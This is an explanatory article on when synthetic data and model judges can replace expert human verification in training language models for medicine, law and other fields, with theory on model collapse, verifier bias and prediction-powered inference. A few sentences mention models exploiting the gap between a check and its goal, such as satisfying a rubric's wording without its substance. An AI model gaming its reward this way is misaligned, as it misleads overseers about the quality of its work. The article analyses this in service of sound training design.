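# Human verification and synthetic data in domains without an automatic checker

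## Automatic checkers, human verification and synthetic data

Developers train a language model, a program that generates text, on examples of good work and on judgements of the model's own attempts. The source of those judgements depends on the task. If the model writes a function that sorts a list of numbers, a unit test can check it in milliseconds. The test is a short program that runs the function on a few lists and compares the results with the right ones, and the developer can run it on the next million attempts for almost nothing. But no program can check whether a discharge summary, the report on a hospital stay sent to the patient's family doctor, omits a change of medication the doctor needed to know about. Nor can a program determine whether a legal memo's argument about a client's case would stand up in court. A specialist has to read the document, and a second specialist may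 well disagree with the first.

Expert grading is slow, and experts often disagree. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) collected work tasks from 44 occupations and had professionals compare the results. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the experts agreed 71% of the time. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal writing, cites a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 correctors marked each script with a sample solution in front of them. The highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale that ends at 18. Some of that spread is error, but some arises because a legal problem often has more than one defensible solution, and no answer key can list every acceptable text.

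An *automatic checker* is a program that decides whether an answer is correct without human judgement. Examples include unit tests and proof checkers, which check each step of a formal mathematical proof. Developers who have no such program can pay for *human verification*, in which people establish whether data or outputs are good, or use *synthetic data*, which are training examples, labels or preferences produced by a model rather than by a person or a measurement. Synthetic data are far cheaper, but it is much less clear how far they can replace human work in medicine, law, finance, writing and many other professional fields.

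A *verifier* is any program, person or model that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate example. A *model judge* is a language model used as a verifier.

### How much a program can check

Tasks vary in how completely a program can check them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual tasks that a program can check completely, with their checkers: algebra software or a proof checker for mathematics, unit tests for code, a database lookup for factual questions, and the final result for games.

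A unit test for a function that takes a list covers only the lists its author thought of, so the function can pass and still crash on an empty list. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes such checks as one-sided, because a failure is evidence of an error, while a pass means only that none of the errors it checks for turned up. A model in training can also exploit the difference between the check and the goal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training failures, gives the example of search questions scored by how many words the answer shares with a reference. This score is easy to compute and reproducible, but it rewards imprecise answers. Strictly, then, a task is fully checkable only if passing the check is nearly equivalent to doing the task correctly. Mathematics with a single exact answer is close to that standard, but much web search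 is not, even though a program can score it.

Discharge summaries fall in the middle of the scale, where a program can check some of what matters. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026) separated layout (is there a medication section, does it use bullet points?) from content (is the medication correct and complete?). A program could check most of the layout. The clinicians on the study's panel agreed more about layout (median 96.8%) than about content (median 83.9%), and they agreed least about medication. Layout had no bearing on how good they thought a summary was overall, but content did, so a program that checked only layout would not have measured what affected their overall judgment.

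Rubrics are an attempt to make more of an answer's content checkable. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria, often written by experts, that a person or program uses to grade an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) requires the criteria to be explicit, organised, separable from one another and independently verifiable. In the most fine-grained rubrics, each criterion is a single yes-or-no proposition. A rubric for a discharge summary might give five points for "names every drug that the hospital stopped" and two for "gives a date for the follow-up appointment".

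A person or a model judge still has to apply most such criteria, so a rubric is not an automatic checker, though it can look like one in use. It does narrow the question. In *MKA* (2026), a set of professional tasks with rubrics, pairs of experts gave the same verdict on a criterion 99.8% of the time. Rubrics can't be credited with the whole difference between this and the 71% in *GDPval*, because the tasks differ and because it is easier to agree on a pass-or-fail verdict on one item than on a preference between two whole pieces of work. The high agreement also depends on what the rubrics contained, which was computed values, tolerances, required fields and formatting rules. Experts would have agreed less often on a criterion such as "weighs the risks sensibly". A rubric can also miss good work because, as Nagl points out, it credits a defensible alternative solution only if its author listed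 that solution or the grader is willing to depart from the list.

In the domains furthest from having an automatic checker, work can be assessed only by human judgement or by its eventual outcome. Creative writing depends on the judgement of readers. The outcomes of corporate strategy and venture capital arrive years later, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that verification costs more when this delay is longer and when fewer people have the experience to judge the work in the meantime.

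Judgement and late outcomes are different problems, and Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a way to separate them. Write $X$ for what the model has in front of it and $Y$ for the output someone wants. The share of the uncertainty about $Y$ that $X$ can resolve is

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the output and $I(X;Y)$ the part of it that disappears once one knows $X$. Whatever is left over has two parts:

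$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u.$$

The part $\delta_r$ comes from missing context that somebody could in principle supply, such as another blood test. The part $\delta_u$ comes from matters of taste or culture that have no fixed value, so more context can't remove it. A formal proof has neither part. In this classification, medical diagnosis has only $\delta_r$, and creative writing has $\delta_u$.

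This classification is based on whether a right answer exists, not on whether anyone can recognise it in time. A diagnosis may have a definite right answer that nobody can confirm for six months, and a developer who needs a grade this week is then no better off than with a poem. But whether a right answer exists still affects how long people remain necessary. Better records or faster tests could take over some of the work where the obstacle is missing context, but where it is taste, human judgement is the only standard.

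Work within a single profession also falls at different points on the scale. In a tax memo, a program can redo the arithmetic and look up whether the cited cases exist. A rubric might partly cover whether those cases support the argument. An experienced lawyer, or the court itself, has to judge whether a court would accept the arrangement.

### What people do and what models can generate instead

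The role people play depends on the training method. *Fine-tuning* takes a model already trained on a large body of general text and trains it further on a smaller set of prompts with good answers. This raises the probability of those answers piece by piece, so someone or something must write them first.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces several answers to a prompt and a verifier scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, without anyone having to write an example answer. The score can come from an automatic checker. Where none exists, developers have often collected people's rankings of answers and trained a second model to predict them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

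A hospital that wanted a model to write discharge summaries could employ clinicians in several ways. They could write summaries for the model to imitate, label a model's summaries as acceptable or not, or correct the sentences that are wrong. They could rank two summaries of the same stay, or write the rubric that others use for grading. They could also audit a finished dataset, or the output of a model already in use, by checking a sample to estimate how much of it is bad, including what other verifiers missed.

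The products of this work probably stay useful for different lengths of time. A ranking applies to one pair of answers. A rubric can be used to grade thousands of answers, until medical practice changes or the model's answers begin to satisfy the rubric's wording without its substance. An audit's findings hold for the model the auditors examined and may not hold for its successor.

Models can generate nearly every kind of data that people provide, including inputs (new questions, invented patient histories), labels on existing material, whole answers, and preferences between answers. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) finds that all of these are in current use but that they have displaced people more in some uses than in others. For fine-tuning, generated answers have largely replaced human-written ones, because models now write better answers at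 scale than most people can. For preferences, academic work finds that synthetic data performs about as well as human data, yet the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, models do much of the scoring, while people still create the tests and the reference labels.

"Synthetic" here describes how the data were produced, not whether they are false. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) state this explicitly in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*. Under their definition, even a model's worked solutions to real exam problems are synthetic once a checker has accepted them for training. Medical writers often use the word differently. Deschepper and colleagues studied summaries based on "synthetic" letters, which were real patient records that a physician had altered by hand to protect identities. Those letters are human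 work under the definition above.

Which model produced the data also matters. In *distillation*, a developer trains a weaker model on the output of a stronger one, and the weaker model can learn some of what the stronger one does better. But the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use, and the stronger model's ability no doubt came partly from human data that its own developer paid for. A model can instead supply its own data. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which the model invents prompts by playing various personas, answers them and then chooses between its own answers, without any prompts or preferences from people.

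Developers can repeat this cycle of producing synthetic data and training the next model on it, and each round is called a *generation*. *Drift* occurs when a model's outputs move away from the real distribution, or from the intended standard, as it trains on synthetic data. *Model collapse* is severe drift over repeated training on generated data, in which rare cases (in a hospital, rare diseases) vanish and outputs become uniform. Lambert associates it mostly with models that train on their own unfiltered output.

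### Volume, information and recurrence

The question of whether synthetic data can replace human data combines at least three questions, each with a different kind of evidence.

Suppose clinicians have graded 500 discharge summaries and the developer wants 50,000 grades. A model judge could supply the other 49,500, but its grades might make the trained model worse. The developer can find out fairly directly by training one model on the clinicians' grades and another on the judge's, provided someone reliable compares the two models.

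Synthetic data may not replace the information in human data, since even a very large dataset can contain little that is new. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data have low noise and high bias. People make scattered mistakes, which tend to cancel out as the labels accumulate. A model judge that slightly overrates long summaries will do so every time, so collecting more of its grades doesn't remove the error.

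Li and colleagues put the point in terms of the data processing inequality, a theorem by which no computation on a set of data can create new information about whatever the data came from. Let $X$ be the task as it really is, $D$ the data at hand and $S$ a signal from outside, such as a verifier's verdicts. Then synthetic data can take a model's information about the task beyond what $D$ contains by at most

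$$I(X;S \mid D),$$

which is what the signal reveals about the task that the data do not already reveal. With no such signal the term is zero. This is a ceiling on information, and it leaves open how much of the information in $D$ a given model has already put to use, so a model may still gain something from reworking old data.

The *anchor* is the outside source of information about quality that training and evaluation depend on. It need not be a person. Li and colleagues count proof checkers, simulated environments, fixed rubrics and even a fixed teacher model as outside signals, provided the signal stays fixed while the model changes. But in a domain without an automatic checker, the rubric or teacher usually derives from someone's judgement or from a measured outcome, such as whether the patient was readmitted to hospital within a month.

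*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), from the fund manager Vanguard, describes a procedure that suggests developers don't have to keep buying human judgement. Experts grade roughly 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades, the researchers turn the explanations into a rubric, and a model judge applies it throughout training. The researchers call this "a small, fixed investment" of expert judgement. More expert work could be needed if financial regulation changes, or if the model produces queries that score well on the rubric but retrieve the wrong documents.

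An *anchoring cost* is a cost that a developer cannot cut to zero without losing the anchor. A *legacy expense* is one that a developer keeps paying only out of habit. If a hospital pays clinicians to write 10,000 summaries that a model would have written equally well, most of the bill is a legacy expense. If it pays them to read a random 200 of the model's summaries and report the errors, and has no other way to learn about them, that is an anchoring cost. The same people may do both jobs under one contract, so the two costs are hard to tell apart from the size of the invoice. An anchoring cost can be small or fall over time, and it may be a single payment if the anchor never goes out of date.

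Some human work fits neither description. Nagl explains that German examination law requires examiners to read every exam script themselves. They would still have to do so even if a model judge graded more consistently than they do.

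## Theory of repeated training on filtered synthetic data

Each time a developer retrains a model on its own output, the model can lose information about the real data. Theorists have studied two main remedies: keeping the original data in the training set, and filtering the synthetic data with a verifier before training. Most of the proofs concern very simple models, such as a straight-line fit, because theorists can track their error exactly from one round to the next.

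### Why unfiltered retraining loses rare cases

Take an invented example. One discharge summary in a thousand concerns a certain rare disease, and a model has learned that frequency perfectly. The developer samples 1,000 summaries from the model and trains the next model on those alone. The chance that the sample contains no case of the disease is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no example of the disease to learn from, and neither will any model after it. The sample might instead contain two or three cases, and then the disease becomes too common for a while. But the frequency keeps wandering from one generation to the next, and zero is the one value from which it can't return. Common conditions wander too, but they start much further from zero. (A neural network smooths over its training data and may still produce a case that its sample lacked, which probably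 slows the loss.)

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* that repeated training on unfiltered synthetic data shifts the distribution of outputs and concentrates them on a few types, according to *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) similarly attributes collapse mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

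Averages drift as well. Suppose each model estimates a single number from $T$ noisy measurements with variance $\sigma^2$. The first estimate has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/T$. The second model is trained only on $T$ synthetic measurements scattered around the first estimate, which adds another $\sigma^2/T$ to the expected squared error. After $n$ generations the expected squared error is $n\sigma^2/T$, so it grows with each round of retraining.

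### Keeping the real data

In that example, each generation's data replace the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most earlier studies assumed this, although training sets in practice have tended to grow. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and its third on 15 trillion, presumably as human and machine text accumulated together.

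Accumulation changes the arithmetic. If the developer adds each new batch to everything collected before, the $n$th batch makes up only $1/n$ of the pile. Its fresh error moves the estimate by $1/n$ of its size and adds only $1/n^2$ as much squared error as the first batch did. The total is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{T},$$

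however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for linear regression, where earlier work had shown that replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. Volume alone doesn't produce the bound. If the developer throws the old data away but generates an ever larger batch, $n$ times the original size at round $n$, the terms shrink only as $1/n$, and their sum grows without limit, though slowly.

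They then tested the contrast on neural networks by training small language models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories and having each model write the training stories for the next. Replacing the data raised the test error at every model size, while accumulating the data kept it level or lowered it. In a control run, models trained on purely synthetic sets as large as the accumulated ones still deteriorated, but more slowly. The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the original data were themselves synthetic in the sense used here. The experiment therefore tests the value of keeping a fixed original dataset, regardless of whether people or models wrote it.

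The results for images were less reassuring. With replacement, a network trained on 200,000 photographs of faces eventually produced essentially one face. With accumulation, it still varied the main features, such as gender, but it no longer seemed to generate glasses and other accessories, and its test error rose slowly. A model can therefore lose less common features even when its average error is bounded, and in a medical dataset those features could be the ones that matter.

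Part of the disagreement about whether accumulation "avoids collapse" is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean that the error stays bounded. A developer may care more about whether the final model is as good as one trained on the real data alone, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which it was worse because synthetic data had come to dominate the mixture. If each round adds a synthetic batch the same size as the original dataset, the original data make up a tenth of the training set after nine rounds. Adding fresh real data at each round also prevents collapse, according to studies reviewed in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, but it requires continued data collection.

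In any case, accumulation only limits damage. To add information that the original dataset lacked, the loop needs a signal from outside.

### When an imperfect verifier is enough

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) asked how good a verifier has to be for one round of retraining. In their model, a generator labels examples as one of two types and gets a fraction $p$ of the labels wrong. A verifier then keeps each correctly labelled example with probability $\phi$ and each wrongly labelled one with probability $\psi$. The developer trains a new model on the examples the verifier keeps.

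Among the survivors, correct labels are in proportion to $(1-p)\phi$ and wrong ones to $p\psi$. Correct labels are in the majority exactly when

$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

Feng and colleagues proved that, with unlimited synthetic data, the new model matches the best possible classifier on every example if the generator's error rate is below this breakdown point $p_\star$, and learns the opposite of the truth if it is above. Without any filter, $\psi=\phi$ and the generator may be wrong up to half the time. A perfect verifier has $\psi=0$, so $p_\star=1$ and almost any generator is good enough. A mediocre verifier that keeps 80% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones gives $p_\star=2/3$, so the generator could be wrong 60% of the time and the new model would still match the best possible classifier.

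This optimistic result depends on the assumption of unlimited data in very many dimensions. In simulations with finite data, the change was gradual. With one weak verifier, a classifier tilted 15 degrees away from the true one, training on about 10,000 of the examples it selected gave a better model than training on more of them. This is probably because extra data averages out random mistakes but reinforces any mistake the verifier makes consistently.

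Their first experiment with a neural network used a task with an automatic checker, which let them weaken the verifier by known amounts. They trained a network on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices (numbers that standard software can compute exactly) and counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 1%. The network's single best guess was correct 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time. The candidate it rated most probable was correct only 19.2% of the time, so the network's own confidence did not help identify the correct answers.

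Feng and colleagues then trained new networks on the synthetic answers. Without verification, even a network trained on 10 million examples, 50 times the original training set, was worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. They also let wrong answers through at various rates, and retraining began to help at a $p_\star$ of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that keeps every correct answer and 54% of the wrong ones. They call this close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts, but that rate was about 0.8, so the fit is loose. The network did better than the formula allows, perhaps because wrong eigenvalues vary too much for any one wrong answer to form a majority, as it can when there are only two labels.

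Their second experiment, on news summaries, is nearer to professional work. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-2 on an eighth of a set of 307,000 articles with professionally written summaries, and had it summarise the articles in the whole set. They then compared several ways of choosing which summaries to train on:

- An oracle kept the summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. Training on the best eighth gave a better model than training on the entire set of professional summaries.
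- The newer Llama-3, which they had fine-tuned to write better summaries than the generator, kept those to which it assigned the highest probability. This did about as well as choosing at random.
- Llama-2 itself kept the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability. The resulting model beat the generator.

Llama-3's failure suggests that a better writer is not necessarily a better verifier. In the theory, success depends on how good the generator and verifier are and on how their errors are related. But Llama-3 selected summaries by the probability it assigned to each text and was not asked to grade them, so the result is weak evidence about today's model judges with rubrics. Self-selection succeeded even though no person had judged the summaries. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the articles, most of which the generator had not seen in fine-tuning. Those articles were a source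 of new, human-written information.

The oracle succeeded, but it compared every synthetic summary with a professional summary of the same article, so a developer who could use it would already have plenty of human data. Feng and colleagues argue that in general a verifier only has to rank good answers above bad ones, which is arguably much simpler than writing them. That is plausible for a news summary of a sentence or two, but in the professional tasks of *GDPval*, experts took more than an hour per comparison.

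### Where repeated filtering leads

Yi and colleagues followed the process over many rounds, with a verifier that has a consistent bias. They use linear regression:

$$y = x^\top\theta^\star + \xi.$$

For example, $x$ could be $p$ facts about a hospital patient and $y$ the length of the stay. Then $\theta^\star$ gives the true weight of each fact, and $\xi$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The developer wants to estimate $\theta^\star$.

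The verifier has partial knowledge of the true weights, which Yi and colleagues represent as a ball with centre $\theta_c$ and radius $r$. They assume that the truth lies somewhere inside the ball. The distance from the centre to the truth, $\Delta=\|\theta^\star-\theta_c\|$, is the verifier's bias, and a smaller radius makes it more selective. The developer never learns the centre or the radius. All that comes back is a yes or a no for each data point, and the answer is yes when

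$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c,$$

where $\sigma_c$ is an allowance for noise. In words, the verifier accepts a length of stay if some set of weights in its ball could plausibly have produced it.

The developer first fits the weights to $n_0$ real data points. In each round, the developer generates synthetic points from the current weights, discards those the verifier rejects, and fits new weights to the rest. The developer does not use the real data again.

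One round can help or hurt. To a close approximation, the expected squared error afterwards is

$$\sigma^2\sum_{j}\left(\beta_j^2 + \frac{s_j^2 + \beta_j\gamma_j}{\mu_j^2} + \frac{s_j}{n_1}\right),$$

compared with $\sigma^2\sum_j 1/\mu_j^2$ before. Here $\mu_j^2$ measures how much the real data reveal about the $j$th direction, and it grows with $n_0$. The last term is noise from the synthetic sample, which the developer can make negligible by generating more accepted points, $n_1$. The quantities $\beta_j$ and $\gamma_j$ come from the verifier's bias and vanish if its centre is the truth. The factor $s_j$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the scatter survives the filter.

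With an unbiased verifier and plenty of synthetic points, only the $s_j^2/\mu_j^2$ term of the error remains. If $s_j$ is one half in every direction, the error falls to a quarter, about as much as it would with four times as much real data. With a biased verifier, the $\beta_j^2$ term remains however many points the developer generates. A single round of filtering therefore lowers the total error when it reduces random error by more than it adds systematic error.

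Over many rounds, the systematic part of the verifier's error dominates. Suppose the model estimates a single number and the verifier accepts any value between $a$ and $b$. The model produces values scattered around its current estimate. If the estimate is nearer to $b$ than to $a$, the verifier rejects more values above $b$ than below $a$, so the average of the accepted values is lower and the estimate moves down. It stops moving only when the verifier rejects equal amounts on both sides, which happens at the midpoint of $a$ and $b$, regardless of where the true value lies between them.

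For the regression model, write $D_k$ for the expected squared distance between the estimate after $k$ rounds and the verifier's centre. Yi and colleagues showed that each further round obeys

$$D_{k+1} \le \rho^2 D_k + \frac{\rho\,p\,\sigma^2}{n_k}$$

for some $\rho$ below 1, where $n_k$ is the number of accepted points in each direction. The first term is the previous distance, cut by a constant factor. The second is sampling noise, which vanishes if the accepted samples keep growing. So the estimate converges to $\theta_c$. The truth affects the bound only through the first estimate, whose influence dies away. A stricter verifier speeds up the journey without changing where it ends.

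In an invented example, the true value is 10, the verifier's centre is 9.5, and each round halves the distance to the centre.

| Starting estimate | Error at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.875 | 0.688 | 0.5 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.5 |

With every round, the model that starts at 8 improves and the one that starts at 10.1 gets worse. The model that starts at 11 is the easiest to misjudge, because it passes close to the truth and then moves away. If the developer measures progress with the same verifier that filters the data, all three models seem to keep improving, since all three approach 9.5. The developer would need a second source of information about the truth to detect the problem.

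A halving doesn't require a strict verifier either. In the one-number version of the model, a verifier that accepts everything within 1.4 standard deviations of its centre produces roughly this rate. Once the estimate is near the centre, this verifier rejects only about one value in six.

Repeated filtering improves the model in the long run only if the verifier's bias is smaller than the model's initial error. More real data reduce that initial error, so the same verifier can help a developer with little real data but hurt one with a lot.

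The proof also covers a verifier that rejects in only one direction. The interval is then unbounded on one side, so the estimate has no value to settle at and can drift without limit. In this model, if a clinician rejected summaries for being too long but never for being too short, repeated training would shrink the summaries towards zero length.

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on only 500 real images. Their verifier was a second network, trained on up to 60,000 real images to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round, they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the verifier rated most real, then retrained the generator on those.

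After 40 rounds, the best generator reached a Fréchet Inception Distance of 21.17. This measures the statistical difference between generated and real images, so lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images reached 17.56. Without the filter, quality collapsed. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, gains were smaller and stopped earlier, and in some cases quality deteriorated. When the generator started from all 60,000 images, the verifier had no information that the generator lacked, and filtering no longer improved the generator, though it still prevented collapse.

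The results were less favorable on a second measure, the negative evidence lower bound, which assesses how well the generator accounts for real images held back from training. Lower is again better. The score improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, ending at about 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 images per round affected how fast the score changed but hardly affected its final value. The digits kept getting sharper even as the score worsened, because the verifier selected for realistic appearance and disproportionately rejected digits that were hard to generate. The generator's images therefore looked more realistic but covered the real data less well.

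They also used SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, on XSUM, a set of news summaries. They fine-tuned it on 12.5% of the training set, had it summarise the training articles, and kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written references. Over 15 rounds, performance rose and then levelled off. Without the filter, it fluctuated around its starting value and did not collapse. As with the oracle of Feng and colleagues, the verifier relied on a human summary for every article, so the experiment confirms the shape of the curve but does not show any saving in human work.

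### How strict a verifier should be

Even a verifier with no bias can be too strict. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) analysed a linear regression in which the verifier accepts a synthetic answer if it is within $\delta$ of the exact truth. The model adds random noise of scale $\tilde\sigma$ to its answers, which corresponds roughly to the randomness with which a language model samples words.

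Some noise in a model's answers can improve the results of retraining, even when $\delta$ is small. Suppose a model underestimates older patients' hospital stays by two days and gives nearly the same answer every time. A strict verifier rejects almost all its answers about older patients and accepts those about younger ones, which were already right. Retraining on the accepted answers then teaches the model very little. If its answers vary more, a few about older patients will be close to the truth by chance. The verifier keeps these, and retraining on them reduces the model's error. With too much noise, however, few answers pass, and the new estimate becomes less precise.

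Sheen and Zhou proved that the prediction error does behave this way, with an intermediate amount of noise giving the best result. Tightening the threshold can also make the result worse when the developer updates only some of the model's weights, a common way to save computing power, because fewer samples pass and errors in the frozen weights distort what the others learn. When the developer updates all the weights over repeated rounds, a threshold that is tight relative to the noise shrinks the initial error geometrically, to a floor that depends on the number of samples per round. If the threshold is loose relative to the noise, the initial error shrinks only slowly.

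They tested the pattern on a task in which people had scored the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5. Test error was lowest when the threshold and the noise level were both intermediate. The verifier again used a human score for every pair it checked.

The share of answers that experts reject is therefore a poor measure of how valuable their filtering is to the developer who pays them, because experts who approve only flawless answers may be selecting the easy questions.

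### Filtering by preference

In much creative and professional writing, a verifier chooses the best of several answers without a true value to compare them with. Ferbach and colleagues (2024) analysed repeated training on such choices. As Yi and colleagues describe the result, the model converges on the set of outputs with the highest reward, expected reward reaches its maximum, and diversity collapses.

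A mild preference is enough to produce this. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model writes summaries in two styles equally often, and that readers choose the first style over the second 60% of the time. Each round, the developer shows readers pairs of summaries drawn at random and trains the next model on the winners. If the first style's share is $s$, its share in the next round is

$$s + 0.2\,s(1-s).$$

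The share of the style that most readers prefer rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 89% after ten and nearly 99% after twenty. The other style almost disappears, even though four readers in ten would have chosen it and no reader made a mistake.

Selection causes this loss by removing whatever is less popular, so a larger sample would not prevent it. Unfiltered training, by contrast, loses rare diseases by chance. Where people's tastes legitimately differ, a developer who wants to preserve the range has to design the selection to do so, for example by choosing winners separately for each style.

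### Human verifiers and better models

None of these theorems specifically models a human verifier. They represent the verifier as a ball, a pair of probabilities or a threshold, and it needs information that the generator lacks. Yi and colleagues say explicitly that a better model can provide this information as well as a human can, and they used a neural network as the verifier in their digit experiment. A developer whose model lags behind the best may therefore be able to use a stronger model as its verifier. In a domain without an automatic checker, the developer of the strongest model has to rely on people or measured outcomes.

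Even then, the people don't have to take part in every round. The network that judged the digits used the same set of real images in all 40 rounds, much as Vanguard's model judge used a rubric that experts had given input on once. The theorems alone therefore don't show that the human work has to be repeated.

Human verifiers have centres too. If the clinicians who filter a hospital's summaries consistently undervalue notes on a patient's home circumstances, a model trained on their verdicts will converge on summaries that include too little about those circumstances, and hiring more clinicians with the same training won't help. Their bias limits how good the model can become, just as a model judge's does, and a model that starts above that limit will get worse.

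The form of the error matters more than whether a human made it. In the analysis by Feng and colleagues, a verifier can make many scattered mistakes and still be useful if the developer has enough data. In the analysis by Yi and colleagues, a consistent mistake is permanent. If Lambert's rule of thumb about noise and bias holds for verification in general, it favours people more when the developer plans many rounds of training than when there is only one. But the rule is a generalisation, and a developer would have to measure the bias in each case. The German exam correctors who disagreed widely might have shared a standard and applied it inconsistently, or they might have held different standards. If their standards differed, the result of repeated training would depend on which correctors the developer had hired.

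How far these results carry over to large language models is less clear. Linear regression has one true set of weights, but Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single true model. For questions of taste, the claim that a model converges to the verifier's centre and not to the truth then loses its meaning, because there is no separate truth. The remaining questions are whose taste the model adopts and how much variety it loses. A medication list does have a right answer, so the distinction still applies there, and experiments that retrain models on clinical data test it more closely than experiments on images of digits.

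## Theory of how many human labels a model judge can save

Because a verifier's consistent bias does lasting damage over many rounds of filtering, a developer needs to know how large the bias is. Without an automatic checker, the developer has to compare the verifier's verdicts with people's verdicts or with measured outcomes. Statisticians have worked out how many human verdicts this takes when a model judge can supply its own at almost no cost.

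Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of a model's discharge summaries is acceptable, and a clinician's verdict on one summary (a *label*) costs $50. If the true share is about 80%, labels on 400 randomly chosen summaries would estimate it to within about 4 percentage points and cost $20,000. A model judge could grade 100,000 summaries for much less, but if it were consistently too lenient, its estimate would be too high no matter how many summaries it graded.

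### Correcting the judge's average

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines the judge's grades with clinicians' grades. The judge grades a large number of summaries, which gives a first estimate. Clinicians and the judge both grade a small random sample, and the developer corrects the first estimate by adding the clinicians' average score on that sample minus the judge's. Suppose the judge passes 90% of 10,000 summaries. On another 200, it passes 91% and the clinicians pass 82%. The judge is about 9 points too lenient, so the corrected estimate is 81%.

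Write $f$ for the judge's score and $Y$ for the clinician's, with $N$ summaries that only the judge has graded and $n$ that both have. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_j - f(X_j)\bigr).$$

Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator. It is right on average however bad the judge is, because the second sum measures the judge's bias and removes it. Its variance is

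$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n},$$

compared with $\sigma_Y^2/n$ for the clinicians' labels alone. The first term all but disappears if the judge grades enough summaries. The second shrinks only with more human labels, but the clinicians now have to measure only the gap between themselves and the judge. If the two usually agree, that gap varies much less from one summary to the next than the verdicts do.

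If they often disagree, the gap varies more than the verdicts, and the judge makes the estimate worse. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) fixed this in *PPI++* by giving the judge's contribution a weight, which they choose from the data to minimise the variance. For a useless judge the weight falls to about zero, which leaves the human labels alone. With the best weight, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}\right),$$

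where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the clinicians'.

The method requires that the labelled summaries come from the same population as the rest, and that the judge not depend on the labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasises the second condition. If a developer rewrites the judge's instructions until it matches the clinicians on those 200 summaries, the judge will agree with the clinicians more on those summaries than on the rest, so the correction will need fresh labels.

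The method corrects only the average. Individual verdicts stay as they were, so a judge that scores answers during training keeps its bias.

### How the saving depends on correlation

With unlimited judged items, $n/N$ goes to zero and the variance falls by the factor $1-\rho^2$. To match the precision of $n^*$ human labels, the developer therefore needs

$$n = n^*(1-\rho^2).$$

The squared correlation is the share of the variation in the clinicians' verdicts that the judge's scores predict. Scoring more summaries with the judge reduces the sampling error from that share, but reducing the error from the rest requires more verdicts from clinicians.

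For the hospital, which would otherwise buy 400 labels:

| Correlation with clinicians | Labels needed, unlimited judged summaries | Cost at $50 each | Labels needed, 4,000 judged summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | $20,000 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 300 | $15,000 | 308 |
| 0.7 | 204 | $10,200 | 215 |
| 0.9 | 76 | $3,800 | 83 |
| 0.99 | 8 | $400 | 9 |

A correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter of the labels. The number needed falls to zero only if the judge matches the clinicians perfectly, and the hospital would need labels to confirm that. The bottom row is too optimistic because the formula treats the variances as known, and eight labels are too few to estimate them well.

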